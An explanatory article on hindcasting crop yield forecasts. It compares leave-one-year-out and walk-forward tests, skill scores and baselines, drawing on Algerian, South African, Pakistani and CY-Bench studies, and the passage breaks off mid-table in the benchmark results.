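# Hindcasting crop yield forecasts: how replaying past seasons measures skill, and what the cut-off date reveals

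## Yield forecasts, hindcasts and how they are scored

A crop yield forecast estimates, before harvest, the weight of crop a region will produce per unit of land. Most countries report yield in tonnes per hectare; the United States uses bushels per acre. A hindcast makes the same kind of estimate for a past season. The forecaster picks a date in, say, 2010, sets aside all later information, forecasts the 2010 harvest, and compares the result with the yield the statistical office later reported. People in finance call this backtesting. Much of the evidence for newer forecasting systems comes from hindcasts, and small choices in setting one up can make the same system look good or mediocre.

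Yield differs from production, which is the total tonnage. Official forecasters usually calculate production by multiplying expected yield by crop area, according to *Crop Yield Forecasting* (2016), a survey of national practice by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). An error in one factor can therefore offset an error in the other. In *A Pre- and Post-Report Look at the 2026 U.S. Corn Yield*, Ibendahl (2026) compared his August forecast with that of the US Department of Agriculture (USDA). His yield was higher, at 183.0 bushels an acre against 180.7 (about 11.5 and 11.3 tonnes a hectare), but the two production forecasts were nearly identical, with his slightly lower, because USDA had just raised its estimate of the harvested area and he was still using the June figure.

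Farmers use yield forecasts to decide when to sell. USDA NASS's *USDA unlocks the power of producer insights* (2026) also lists grain handlers, exporters, lenders and crop insurers among the users of the August forecast. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre runs a system whose forecasts help the Commission manage farm markets and respond to weather damage, according to the centre's *Crop monitoring and yield forecasting in the EU and neighbourhood*. Traders react to new forecasts within the day. On 10 November 2026, USDA lowered its corn yield forecast to 179.6 bushels per acre, according to DTN Progressive Farmer's *USDA Lowers Corn Yield to 179.6 BPA* (2026). The corn and soybean figures were both below market expectations, and AgriNews' *Production surprise sparks short-term bullish bump* (2026) described a brief rise in the market.

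### How forecasters arrive at a number

The oldest way to forecast yields is to survey farmers and then measure crops in the field. For its August forecast, USDA asks farmers what yields they expect. From late August, its field staff also count plants and ears in sample fields, and USDA uses those counts in its September forecast. South Africa's Crop Estimates Committee also combines farmer surveys with field measurements of maize and wheat, and its analysts set the final figure by consensus.

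Regression replaces the survey with a statistical relation between past yields and something observable during the season. Ibendahl's model, a simple case, fits yield in each of 18 states to a straight-line trend and to 30 years of USDA's weekly crop condition ratings, which run from very poor to excellent. Other regressions use rainfall, temperature or a greenness index, a satellite measure of green vegetation. Such models are cheap, but FAO points out that they are most precise for years close to the average of those used to fit them, while the people who need forecasts care most about abnormal years.

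A crop growth simulation computes a plant's development and biomass from the weather, given a planting date, a variety, the soil and the available nutrients and water. Machine learning takes the statistical approach with more flexible functions, such as ensembles of decision trees or neural networks, which can capture thresholds and interactions that a straight line cannot. Kallenberg, Paudel and colleagues (2026) write in *CY-Bench*, a public test dataset for maize and wheat forecasts, that simulations are hard to parametrise across many regions, while machine learning typically needs good data over large areas and many years.

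Large agencies mix these methods. The Joint Research Centre, for example, combines satellite and weather data, growth simulation, statistics and its analysts' judgement. Hindcasting suits the parts of such a system that run as a fixed calculation. Researchers can rerun a computer model on the weather of 2010, but they cannot now ask farmers what they expected in August 2010 or make an analyst forget how that year ended.

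### Why test on past seasons

A region produces one yield figure a year, so a forecaster who starts today will need twenty years to collect twenty results. By then the satellites, the crop varieties and probably the model will have changed. FAO asks that forecasts have root mean square errors below 5 or 10% and no systematic error, and concedes that verifying this usually takes several years of operation.

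Adding regions to a hindcast provides less independent evidence than the number of data points suggests. *Yield forecasting with machine learning and small data* (Meroni, Waldner and colleagues, 2021) hindcasts cereal yields in Algeria, with 408 data points for durum wheat from 24 provinces over 17 years. Droughts tend to hit many provinces in the same year, so these points cover only 17 seasons of weather and are not 408 independent trials.

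A hindcast takes its twenty results from archived data. Sabo, Meroni and colleagues (2025), in *From Rows to Yields*, replayed the South African summer seasons of 2002 to 2023. Their full search over machine-learning set-ups took 14 days on a computing cluster, while TabPFN, a neural network pre-trained on millions of artificial tables, took about six minutes a crop. They then forecast the 2024 harvest in early April, while the crop was still in the field. This was an issued forecast, the term used here for one published before the result is known.

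The satellite greenness data that many yield forecasting systems use begin around 2000, so even a model with decades of yield statistics often has little more than twenty seasons for training and testing.

### The task and its cut-off date

Kallenberg and colleagues give the forecasting task a formal definition. Each case is a region r in a season s. Its inputs are a set of time series X, covering weather, soil moisture and greenness from the start of the season up to a time T, and a set of fixed regional facts z, such as how much water the soil can hold. The target Y is the end-of-season yield in the official statistics:

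Y(r,s) = f( X(r,s) from season start to T, z(r); θ ) + ε(r,s)

Here f is the model, θ is the set of numbers the forecaster estimates from other seasons, and ε is the part of the yield the model doesn't explain. To forecast a new season, the forecaster feeds its X and z into f with the estimated θ. In practice the series may begin before planting, since rain that fell before sowing can still be in the soil. In Kallenberg and colleagues' software, it begins 90 days before the season starts.

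T is the cut-off date, the last day whose data the forecast may use. In a hindcast, the inputs for the replayed season must stop at T, and that season's yield must not be used to estimate θ. Inputs for the other seasons also stop at T, so that the model is fitted to the relationship between data from an unfinished season and the final yield. Each cut-off date therefore needs its own fitted model. Meroni and colleagues made eight hindcasts for every Algerian season, one at the start of each month from December to July. The April model used only data from November to the end of March.

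Forecasters state the cut-off as a calendar date, as a share of the season elapsed, or through the lead time, which is the time left until harvest. The three are easy to convert once the season has a start and an end. Sabo, Meroni and colleagues (2024), in *Technical note on Global Yield Forecasting v 1.0*, give an average North African season of 23 ten-day periods, from the end of September to the middle of May. Three quarters of 23 is a little over 17, which puts the 75% cut-off in mid-March:

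| Cut-off date | End of September | Late January | Mid-March | Mid-May |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of season elapsed | 0% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| Time left in the season | about 230 days | about 115 days | about 60 days | none |

Two conventions cause confusion. In the CY-Bench dataset, a "quarter-of-season" forecast is made with a quarter of the season left, so it corresponds to the 75% column above and not to an early forecast. Many systems also define the end of the season as the point where greenness fades in satellite data, which need not be when the crop is harvested. In South Africa, an early-April cut-off falls at about 75% of the summer season for every crop. Soybean harvest starts in May, about a month after that cut-off, but farmers leave maize to dry in the field and are still harvesting it at the end of July.

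### Errors, skill and baselines

Write y for the reported yield in a given year, ŷ for the forecast, ȳ for the mean of the reported yields, and n for the number of years. Σ means a sum over the years. The scores in common use all start from the squared errors:

Mean square error (MSE) = Σ(ŷ − y)² / n

Root mean square error (RMSE) = √MSE

Relative error = 100 × RMSE / ȳ

R² = 1 − Σ(ŷ − y)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

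Skill = 1 − MSE of the forecast / MSE of the baseline

Root mean square error is in tonnes per hectare, like the yield itself, and squaring makes one large miss count for more than several small ones. Dividing it by the mean yield gives a percentage that allows rough comparison between crops. R² compares the forecast with the average yield of the test years. It equals 1 for a perfect forecast and falls below 0 for one that is worse than using that average. Skill is calculated in the same way, but it compares the forecast with one that somebody could have made at the time.

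That rival is the baseline. In the null model the forecast for a province is its average yield in the other years. The trend model runs a straight line through yield against year and reads off the value for the season in question, which captures the slow gains from better seed and more fertiliser. The peak-greenness model uses one fact about the current season, the highest value that the greenness index has reached:

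yield = a × (maximum greenness) + b

with a and b estimated separately for each region. Other choices are possible. Fedorchenko, Kopishynska and colleagues, working with short Ukrainian records, include last year's yield carried forward unchanged, and argue that nobody should accept a machine-learning model that fails to beat such transparent rules.

In Algeria, simple baselines beat up to 60% of the machine-learning set-ups that Meroni and colleagues tried, although the best set-up always beat them. Early in the season, a forecast may hardly differ from a baseline. For example, Ben Aoun, Biavetti and colleagues (2026), in *Crops exit from winter dormancy in favourable conditions*, based the first EU yield forecasts of the 2026 season mostly on historical trends. The global system that the 2024 technical note describes shows users the hindcast R² and root mean square error beside each forecast,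 and issues no forecast where R² is 0.3 or lower. It highlights in pink any forecast based on past yields alone, because a drought in the current season could not change that number.

### A worked example

Suppose a region reported the yields below in five successive years, and a model produced the hindcasts beside them. The null column gives the mean yield of the other four years. All figures are in tonnes per hectare.

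| Year | Reported | Hindcast | Error | Null model | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 4.2 | +0.2 | 4.50 | +0.50 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 4.8 | −0.2 | 4.25 | −0.75 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 3.8 | +0.8 | 4.75 | +1.75 |
| 4 | 5.5 | 5.1 | −0.4 | 4.13 | −1.38 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 4.6 | +0.1 | 4.38 | −0.13 |

The squared errors of the hindcasts add up to 0.89. Dividing by five gives a mean square error of 0.178, and its square root is 0.42 t/ha, or 9.6% of the mean yield of 4.4. The null model's squared errors add up to 5.78, so its mean square error is 1.16 and its root mean square error is 1.08 t/ha. Skill is 1 − 0.178/1.16, or about 0.85, which means the hindcasts' squared error is 85% lower than the null model's. A trend line, fitted each time to the other four years, does slightly worse here than the null model, with a root mean square error of 1.13 t/ha, and the hindcasts' skill against it is 0.86.

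R² for the same hindcasts is lower, 0.76, because its formula compares them with a flat line through the average of all five years, including the year under test, whose yield no forecaster would know. Leaving a year out of the average, as the null model does, multiplies the gap between that year and the average by n/(n − 1), so the null model's R² is always 1 − (n/(n − 1))². With five years that is −0.56. With the 17 years of the Algerian study it is −0.13, the figure Meroni and colleagues report for all three of their cereals. A negative R² for a null model therefore does not indicate a mistake.

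Year 3, the worst harvest, accounts for 72% of the hindcasts' total squared error. The model forecast a poor yield that year, but its figure was 3.8 and the actual yield was 3.0. It also forecast too low in the best year, so its forecasts span a narrower range than the yields did. The squared correlation between forecast and outcome, which is often also written R², is still 0.99, because correlation reflects whether the forecasts rise and fall with the yields but not whether they do so by enough. The R² based on squared error would therefore have been more useful to someone planning food imports for year 3.

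For Algerian barley in May, the best machine-learning model had a national relative error of 13.1%, against 20.8% for peak greenness and 32.0% for the null model. Its skill, calculated as one minus the squared ratio of the errors, was 0.83 relative to the null model but only 0.60 relative to peak greenness. Errors by province were much larger, at 30.3% for the machine-learning model and 44.2% for the null model, because errors in different provinces partly cancel out in a national figure.

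R² can also overstate a model's skill when it is calculated across regions. Across provinces within a single year, the null model for durum wheat reached an R² of 0.42 with no information about the season, because some provinces yield more than others every year. When a study pools all its regions and years into one R², these regional differences raise the score, but they don't help a user tell whether this year will be bad.

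A small relative error means little without a baseline to compare it with. In Sabo and colleagues' South African hindcasts, machine learning and TabPFN had errors of 7.4% and 8.9% for maize, but neither was significantly better than the trend line. For soybeans, the errors were larger, at 13.5% and 15.1%, but both models clearly beat every baseline, which is better evidence of skill.

### What counts as a fair test

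All these scores measure only hindcast accuracy. Meroni, Collivignarelli and colleagues, whose system covers 91 countries, warn in *EO and agrometeorological data-driven crop yield forecasting at national and sub-national scales* that forecasts may be poor in a live season despite good hindcast accuracy, for instance when something absent from the data drives the yield. Forecasters disagree about how closely a test has to imitate a live season.

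Some argue that the model for each past year should learn from all the other years, earlier and later, because the records are too short to leave any out. Others insist on replaying the years in order and learning only from earlier ones, since a live forecaster has no data from later years. The strictest group counts only forecasts issued before the harvest result was known, because anyone who builds a replay already knows how the seasons ended.

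## The case for leaving out one past year at a time

In a leave-one-year-out test, a forecaster with yields for 2001 to 2023 fits the model to 22 of those years, predicts the remaining one, and repeats this until each year has been predicted. The model that predicts 2010 therefore learns from 2011 and 2012 as well as from 2009, which would be impossible in a live forecast. The Joint Research Centre nevertheless uses this test for its machine-learning forecasts, and CY-Bench uses it too.

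Kallenberg and colleagues built CY-Bench because most earlier studies had chosen their own countries, data and scoring, which made their methods hard to compare. The dataset holds official maize yields from 38 countries and wheat yields from 29, in some countries down to the county or municipality. Its weather and greenness data cover 2003 to 2023. The team preferred sources updated in near real time, so that a model tested on CY-Bench could also run during a live season. It has no data on pests, crop varieties or irrigation because few countries report them.

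### Why the test holds out whole years

The usual way to test a statistical model is to set aside a random fifth of the data. If a forecaster does this with the Algerian durum wheat data, on average about 19 of each year's 24 provinces land in the training data and five in the test data. If a drought hit the whole north one year, the model trains on many of that season's poor harvests before predicting the rest. It can match the test provinces to the training provinces through their similar rainfall and greenness, and can even pick up losses whose cause is not among its inputs, such as an outbreak of disease. A live forecaster in April has no harvest figures from the current season.

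Meroni and colleagues ruled out random splitting in Algeria because every year would appear in both the training and the test data. Kallenberg and colleagues make the same argument and note that many earlier studies split at random, including the public dataset SustainBench.

Asif, Asif and colleagues (2026) describe an extreme case in *Crop Yield Prediction for Punjab, Pakistan*. They had merged wheat and maize yields with a temperature file that held nine readings per year, which copied every yield nine times. A random split then put copies of the same harvest in both the training and test sets, and XGBoost, a method that adds up many small decision trees, scored an R² of 0.994. When they held out whole years instead, the same model on the same rows scored −0.20. The copies caused most of the inflation, but even without them a random split gave an R² of 0.54, against 0.24 for leave-one-year-out.

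A random split overstates a model's skill more when regions share more of the variation in yield. In a second dataset, of wheat yields in 36 Punjab districts over 13 seasons, Asif and colleagues found that permanent differences between districts explained 85% of the variance and the season only 7%. Forecasting each district's average gave nearly the same error with random splits (0.263 t/ha) as with whole seasons held out (0.261 t/ha). Adding the season's true average deviation, which a forecaster learns only after harvest, still cut the error to 0.199 t/ha. In countries where drought drives yields, the season explains more of the variance, so a random split can leak more information. Baatz (2025), in *Generalization and Feature Attribution in Machine Learning Models for Crop Yield*, found that tree-based models and neural networks for German districts all did well on a test split by region,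 but much worse on separate years.

### Short records and rare droughts

A forecaster could also hold out whole years while replaying them in order. The argument for training the model on later years as well is that the records are short. Algeria's has 17 seasons, and some are far shorter. *AgroBench* (2026), a public dataset built on the European Sentinel satellites, covers only the eight seasons from 2017 to 2024. It uses leave-one-year-out, so each of its eight models learns from seven years.

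A test that runs through the years in order can't start until there are enough earlier years to fit the model. If a forecaster with 17 years of data wants at least ten for training, seven remain for testing, and the first of those seven forecasts comes from a model fitted to only ten years. Leave-one-year-out gives 17 test years, each predicted by a model fitted to the other 16. These models are also closer in the amount of training data to the operational model, which the forecaster fits to all 17 years before the next season.

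The extra test years matter most for bad harvests. Kallenberg and colleagues list the full representation of extreme years in the test as one advantage of leave-one-year-out. In Algeria, Meroni and colleagues could calculate a separate error for the quarter of seasons with the lowest yields, which is what an early-warning service most needs to know. That quarter is about four seasons out of 17 but only one or two out of seven, and the error from a single drought is a poor guide to the error in the next.

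### The nested test, step by step

Most machine-learning models have settings that the forecaster must choose before fitting, such as the depth of a decision tree or the strength of the penalty on large coefficients. Choosing the settings that best predict 2010 and then reporting the error for 2010 would be a form of leakage, because the yield of 2010 would have helped to shape the model. Meroni and colleagues avoid this with two loops, one inside the other. The outer loop tests the model, and the inner loop chooses its settings. With the 17 Algerian years, 2002 to 2018, it works like this:

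1. Set aside one year, say 2010, for the test.
2. From the other 16 years, set aside a second one, say 2005. Fit the model to the remaining 15 years with one candidate setting, and predict 2005.
3. Repeat step 2 until each of the 16 years has been the second one, and average the errors. Do the same for every candidate setting.
4. Take the setting with the lowest average error and fit the model with it to all 16 years.
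5. Predict 2010, using data from that season only up to the cut-off date, and record the error.
6. Put 2010 back, set aside another year, and start again.

Each candidate setting requires 17 × 16 = 272 fits in the inner loop. Meroni and colleagues tried 392 settings for support vector regression, one of their methods, which makes more than 100,000 fits for a single crop, month and choice of inputs. The whole Algerian exercise took 20 days on their computing cluster and would have taken 3.3 years on one four-processor machine.

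Different settings can win in different rounds of the outer loop, so the final score measures the whole procedure, including how it picks settings, rather than one fixed model. For a live season, the forecaster runs the inner loop once on all the years, picks the settings, and fits the model to those same years. Nesting keeps the choice of settings from inflating the score, but it does not help if the forecaster then compares many finished procedures by their outer scores and reports only the best.

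Some versions need less computation. Sabo, Meroni and colleagues (2023), in *Is deeper always better?*, tested neural networks on the same Algerian data with only six inner years, drawn from the low-, middle- and high-yielding thirds of the record, and abandoned unpromising settings early. The design of the inner loop also affects the final model's performance. Sweet, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation strategy impacts the interpretation and performance of machine learning models*, found that models did better on unseen years and regions when the data held out during tuning formed clusters with similar inputs.

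### A side effect: the mean of the other years

Leaving a year out changes the average of the years that remain. If yⱼ is the yield of the year under test and ȳ the mean of all n years, the mean of the others is

ȳ₋ⱼ = (nȳ − yⱼ) / (n − 1)

Removing a bad year raises the average of the remaining years, and removing a good year lowers it. In the worked example above, the null model's highest forecast was therefore for the worst year and its lowest was for the best. The null model always overestimates bad years and underestimates good ones by slightly more than the overall mean would, so its R² is negative. It is −0.13 for the 17 Algerian years, −0.09 for a record of 23 years, and −0.31 for one of eight.

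Austin, Pe'er and Korem point out in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (2024) that the correlation between the left-out value and the mean of the others is exactly −1. Many models pull their predictions towards the average of the training data, especially when the inputs are not very informative, so their predictions partly share this negative correlation with the left-out values. The researchers fed random data to a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes. Guessing should score 0.5 on their scale, but the model averaged 0.23 with leave-one-out testing. The effect was strongest for models with a heavy penalty on large coefficients, so leave-one-out testing tended to select penalties that were too weak. The bias persisted when they nested the test.

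For numerical targets such as yield, the effect was much smaller. On random data the median R² was −0.016, when it should have been 0. The proposed remedy is to drop one more data point from the training set, chosen to bring the set's mean back towards the overall mean, which moved the median R² to −0.009. In a yield record, this would remove another year of training data.

Leaving out one year at a time distorts the root mean square error less than the correlation. If the years are independent draws with variance σ², a live forecaster who averages n − 1 past years should expect a squared error of σ² × n/(n − 1), and the null model's expected squared error under leave-one-year-out is the same. The null model's perfect negative correlation has no counterpart in a live season, because a poor coming harvest does not raise the average of past years. A negative correlation over time in a leave-one-year-out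 test can therefore come from a harmless model that stays close to the average. Defenders of the test consider this fault tolerable because it makes models look worse than they are.

### South African summer crops, 2001 to 2023

Sabo and colleagues used leave-one-year-out to compare old and new methods of forecasting maize, soybean and sunflower yields. They had 23 years of official yields from eight provinces for maize (184 data points), six for soybeans (138) and five for sunflowers (115). The cut-off date was early April, 75% of the way through the season. The inputs were monthly summaries, starting in October, of a greenness index, soil moisture, rainfall, temperature and solar radiation. The models could also use the province's name and its recent yield trend, which the researchers estimated from the previous 12 years only.

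They put three kinds of forecast through the test:

- Conventional machine learning: three methods based on decision trees, support vector regression, Gaussian process regression and a penalised linear regression. The researchers combined these with 14 sets of inputs and several ways of reducing them, and tuned everything with the nested test.
- TabPFN, the pre-trained network, in its default form and as a tuned ensemble of several versions. The default form has no settings to tune, so it needs only the outer loop. For the ensemble, they changed the software's own validation so that it too held out whole years.
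- The null, trend and peak-greenness baselines.

The relative errors were as follows:

| Crop | Best tuned model | TabPFN | TabPFN ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maize | 7.39% | 8.9% | 9.37% |
| Soybeans | 13.51% | 15.1% | 14.81% |
| Sunflowers | 13.59% | 15.04% | 14.93% |

The best tuned model had the lowest error for every crop, but its lead over TabPFN was never statistically significant. Sabo and colleagues used Tukey's test, which checks whether the gap between two average errors is larger than chance would produce when many pairs are compared. The machine-learning models significantly outperformed every baseline for soybeans. No differences were significant for sunflowers, perhaps because sunflower yields vary least from year to year and the greenness data came from a map of maize fields.

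For maize, the machine-learning models significantly beat the null and peak-greenness models but not the trend line. Maize yields rose significantly in every province, so a straight line was already a good forecast.

The record did include several droughts. When the researchers combined the provinces into a national maize yield, both the best tuned model and TabPFN reproduced the drops of 2007, 2015, 2016 and 2019. A trend line cannot reproduce such drops, and a food-security agency may care more about predicting them than about the average error.

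The inner loop takes a lot of computing. The conventional search ran for 14 days and had access to about 500 nodes of the cluster. The TabPFN ensemble took about two hours on a server with one graphics processor. Default TabPFN took six minutes on ordinary processors and 20 seconds on a graphics processor. An agency that must refit its models every year for dozens of countries may reasonably accept an extra percentage point or two of error in exchange for these shorter computing times.

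### The live season of 2024

Sabo and colleagues limited their live forecasts for 2024 to maize and soybeans because no model had significantly beaten the baselines for sunflowers. They compared these forecasts with the estimates that South Africa's Crop Estimates Committee issued from late February to August. Their forecasts differed from the committee's March figures by 10% on average for maize and 22% for soybeans.

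The largest disagreement was in North West province, where the forecasts for both crops were around 50% above the official estimates. The official figure fell outside TabPFN's 95% uncertainty interval for maize but inside the wider interval for soybeans. North West was the only province where the committee put yields below average, but greenness and the other model inputs there were close to normal, so the data did not reflect whatever led the committee to expect a poor harvest.

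The 10% does not confirm the hindcast error of 7 to 9%, because the hindcast errors are root mean square errors against final yields, while the 2024 figures are average differences from another forecast. The committee publishes its final yields in the following calendar year, after accounting for deliveries to grain silos. It also receives machine-learning forecasts as one of its sources, so its later estimates may not be fully independent of this kind of model. The 2024 figures also cover only one season, however many provinces they include.

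### The objection: learning from later years

The main objection to leave-one-year-out is that the model learns from years after the one it predicts. Asif and colleagues show how much this can matter when yields are rising. Using their corrected table of national wheat and maize yields, they gave the calendar year as an input to a random forest, which averages many decision trees. Under leave-one-year-out, the forest's error was 0.141 t/ha, compared with 0.243 for a straight trend line. When they replayed the years in order, the forest's error rose to 0.333 and the trend line's to 0.317. The forest had been interpolating between known years, and it lost its advantage when it had to extrapolate the trend. The replay in order covered fewer test years and gave the models less training data, so the loss of hindsight may not explain the whole increase. Still, the two tests would lead a forecaster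 to choose different models.

Kallenberg and colleagues acknowledge that leave-one-year-out testing assumes the years are independent, which may be too strong an assumption if weather persists from one year to the next or if one year's crop affects the next year's yield. They defend the test as a "practical compromise" for countries with little data and recommend a rolling test, which moves forward through the years, where records are longer. *An empirical, Bayesian approach to modelling the impact of weather* (2020), on maize in the United States, uses a halfway version that also leaves out the years next to the test year but keeps later years that are further away.

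The objection has less force where yields have no trend. A model that relates yield to rainfall and greenness can learn that relation as well from 2011 as from 2009, provided the relation is stable. Algeria's national yields had no significant trend over the 17 years, and Meroni and colleagues expected similar accuracy in operation. The two methods also gave similar results in the Punjab wheat districts, where the trend was modest. XGBoost had an error of 0.258 t/ha with single seasons left out and 0.264 t/ha with the seasons in order. In South Africa, the objection applies less to the soybean result than to the maize result, because only three of the six soybean provinces had a significant trend. The trend input there used only the previous 12 years, so it contained no later harvests, though the models still learned from them.

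The CY-Bench team has since run a walk-forward test on its dataset for every country, not only those with long records. In *Benchmarking the State of AI for Crop Yield Forecasting*, Kallenberg, Saxena and colleagues (2026) chose this test because it imitates a live system, and they tested the last five years available in each country. The same split of the 23-year South African record would test 2019 to 2023. The score would still include the 2019 drought, but 2007, 2015 and 2016 would be used only for training.

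## The case for replaying the years in order

A forecaster who predicts the 2027 harvest has yields up to 2026 at best. A walk-forward test puts every hindcast under the same restriction. The model that predicts 2010 is trained only on yields up to 2009, and the training data grows by one year for each later hindcast. People who prefer this test accept that it leaves fewer years to score, but they argue that training on later harvests can make the measured error far too small wherever yields are rising, falling or changing course.

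### How the test works

Suppose the record runs from 2003 to 2023 and the forecaster wants five test years:

1. Set aside 2019 to 2023 for the test, and 2017 and 2018 for choosing the model's settings.
2. Fit the model to 2003–2016 with each candidate setting, and keep the setting that best predicts 2017 and 2018.
3. Fit the model with that setting to 2003–2018. Predict 2019, using data from that season only up to the cut-off date, and record the error.
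4. Add the 2019 harvest to the training data, refit the model and predict 2020.
5. Carry on in the same way to 2023.

With 30 candidate settings, this takes 35 fits. The nested leave-one-year-out test would need 12,600 in its inner loop for the same 21 years. Some forecasters choose the settings again before every test year, which requires more fits but matches the practice of an agency that retunes its model each season. Others drop the oldest year whenever they add a new one, which keeps the training period the same length and gradually removes old varieties and farming methods from the data.

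The test suits baselines that follow recent yields. *Can Machine Learning Forecast Rice Yields in Data-Constrained Settings* (2026) describes seven forecasts for rice in Sierra Leone, one for each year from 2018 to 2024. The model for the 2018 forecast was trained on data from 2000–2017. The paper tests two simple baselines the same way: the previous year's yield, which is hard to beat when yields change slowly, and the mean of the previous three years.

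Many models also take the previous year's yield as an input. In a leave-one-year-out test of 2010, the training row for 2011 therefore includes the 2010 yield, which is the number the model is supposed to predict. A walk-forward test avoids this because it trains only on years before 2010.

### Wheat models in the 1970s

US government researchers were already testing yield models this way by the early 1980s. LeDuc (1982), in *Evaluation of the Williams-type Spring Wheat Model in North Dakota and Minnesota*, called it a "bootstrap" test, a term statisticians now use for drawing repeated random samples from a dataset. The work was part of AgRISTARS, a joint federal programme on surveying crops from space. The model was a regression on monthly temperature and rainfall, soil texture, topography and a time trend. For each year from 1970 to 1979, LeDuc estimated the coefficients from earlier years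 only, because that was how people applied such models in practice.

Root mean square errors in the crop reporting districts ranged from 0.15 to 0.28 t/ha, or 8.5% to 18.3% of the mean yield. The forecasts for 1974 were poor everywhere. LeDuc also found that the model's fit to its training years suggested more precision than the test years confirmed. The reported errors may be too low, because the weather and soil terms seem to have been chosen by stepwise regression on records running to 1979, with only their coefficients re-estimated for each test year. If so, the choice of terms already reflected the harvests of the 1970s.

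An earlier programme, the Large Area Crop Inventory Experiment (LACIE), apparently used both kinds of test. *Evaluation of LACIE Phase III Yield Models* (Trenchard and Phinney, 1978) lists ten-year results from a "bootstrap" test for Argentina, Australia and the US Great Plains, and from a "jackknife" test for Brazil, India and the Soviet Union. A jackknife normally leaves out one observation at a time. In Buenos Aires province, the bootstrap test gave a root mean square error of 3.59 bushels an acre (0.24 t/ha), about 16% of the mean yield.

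### Extending a trend and filling a gap

The difference between the tests is easiest to see in an invented region where yield climbs by 0.1 tonnes per hectare (t/ha) a year, from 5.0 in year 1 to 5.9 in year 10, then drops to 5.4 and stays there. The table compares three simple forecasts for the years after the drop. The one in the fourth column could be made only in hindsight. All figures are in t/ha, with errors in brackets.

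| Year | Reported | Trend line through all earlier years | Mean of the years on either side | Last year's yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 5.4 | 6.00 (+0.60) | 5.65 (+0.25) | 5.90 (+0.50) |
| 12 | 5.4 | 5.88 (+0.48) | 5.40 (0) | 5.40 (0) |
| 13 | 5.4 | 5.79 (+0.39) | 5.40 (0) | 5.40 (0) |
| 14 | 5.4 | 5.73 (+0.33) | 5.40 (0) | 5.40 (0) |

Nobody could have predicted the drop in year 11 from the earlier yields alone. A live forecaster who extended the trend would have been wrong by 0.6, and a walk-forward test records that error. Averaging the neighbouring years cuts the error to 0.25, because year 12 is already at the new level. Later years also reduce the error of an ordinary trend line in a leave-one-year-out test. When fitted to years 1 to 14 without year 11, the line gives 5.57 for the missing year, an error of 0.17.

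The later rows show a second problem that would be missed in hindsight. Three years after the drop, the trend line is still 0.33 too high, because ten years of growth outweigh three flat years. A forecaster who saw these errors might fit the trend to a shorter period or use last year's yield instead.

Real yield trends do change. According to farmdoc daily (2020), a University of Illinois publication on farm economics, average US soybean yields began to grow faster after 2012, for reasons that are not well understood but probably include earlier planting, better genetics and changes in how southern growers farm. The article projected the 2020 yield with 41 straight lines, each fitted to data ending in 2019 but starting in a different year from 1960 to 2000. Lines starting in the late 1990s gave the highest projections because they put the most weight on the faster recent growth. In a leave-one-year-out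 test of 2013, the training data would include 2014 to 2019, so the model would be fitted to faster growth that no one could have been sure of in 2013. A walk-forward test would exclude those later years, and the forecaster would also have to choose the line's starting year without knowing about them.

### Both tests on the same data

Asif and colleagues ran both tests on their Pakistani data. The reversal they found, in which a random forest beat the trend line only when later years were available, came from a table with 23 years. They then rebuilt the table from FAO's statistics for 1990–2024, which gave 35 test years for leave-one-year-out and 27 for the walk-forward test. The errors, for wheat and maize together, are in tonnes per hectare:

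| Model | One year left out | Years in order |
|---|---|---|
| Straight trend line | 0.292 | 0.339 |
| Random forest, given the year | 0.202 | 0.336 |
| XGBoost, given the year | 0.237 | 0.318 |
| Support vector regression, given the year | 0.228 | 0.366 |
| Trend line plus a forest's correction | 0.290 | 0.372 |

The three models that use the calendar year as an input all beat the trend line when one year is left out, but roughly tie with it when the years are replayed in order. A decision tree predicts by averaging training cases that resemble the new one, so a forest can't continue a rising trend beyond the last years in its training data.

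Both models had fewer test years and less training data in the second test, but the trend line's error rose by only 16%, while the forest's rose by 66%. Much of the forest's advantage therefore probably came from the later years.

The last row shows a forest model used to correct the trend line with national pesticide use and temperature. When each year was left out in turn, temperature made almost no difference to the error. When the years were replayed in order, it increased the error by 0.033 t/ha, with a 95% interval of 0.010 to 0.059. Pesticide use appeared to reduce the error slightly in the first test but increased it in the second. The pesticide data held little information anyway, since FAO had imputed 27 of the 35 figures. A forecaster who relied on the leave-one-year-out test alone might have kept both inputs as harmless.

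The tests sometimes agree. For wheat in the Punjab districts, they ranked all five usable models in the same order. The model that adds a shared trend to each district's average came first, and the random forest came last.

### A benchmark covering 63 national datasets

The walk-forward test that Kallenberg and colleagues ran on CY-Bench covers maize in 36 countries, with 8,211 regions, and wheat in 27 countries, with 3,878. They compared five families of model:

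- Statistical baselines: each region's average yield, and a trend line fitted to a window of five to ten years. Where they found no significant trend, the forecast was the average.
- A crop growth simulation called LPJmL. They adjusted its output to match each region's mean and variance in the training years.
- Conventional machine learning, such as random forests and XGBoost, fed with monthly summaries of weather, soil moisture and greenness.
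- Pre-trained networks for tables: TabPFN, TabICL and TabDPT.
- Neural networks that read the season as a daily sequence, including several transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models.

The researchers first screened the models for each country. They held back the last five years for testing, used the two years before those to choose settings, and trained on everything earlier. Then they fixed the settings and made five yearly forecasts, retraining the models with one more year of data each time. For models that depend on random starting values, they averaged the scores of five runs. They removed reported yields that were implausibly far above the local trend but kept very low ones, which may be genuine crop failures. The main results use data from the whole season; a mid-season version had only slightly larger errors.

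Lasting differences between regions can inflate a pooled score, so the benchmark uses four kinds of score. Below, y is the reported yield, ŷ the forecast, and ȳ the region's mean reported yield over the test years.

| Score | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Overall | Relative error and R² over all regions and test years together |
| Spatial | In each year, correlate y with ŷ across regions; take the median over years |
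| Temporal | In each region, correlate y with ŷ across years; take the median over regions |
| Anomaly | Subtract ȳ from both y and ŷ; correlate the results over all regions and years together |

Each family's representative is the model with the lowest median relative error. These are the medians across countries:

| Crop and model | Relative error (%) | R² | Spatial | Temporal | Anomaly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
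| Maize: trend | 25.4 | 0.18 | 0.71 | −0.27 | −0.10 |
| Maize: LPJmL | 34.1 | −0.31 | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Maize: random forest | 24.8 | 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Maize: TabICL | 24.2 | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Maize: transformer | 23.0 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
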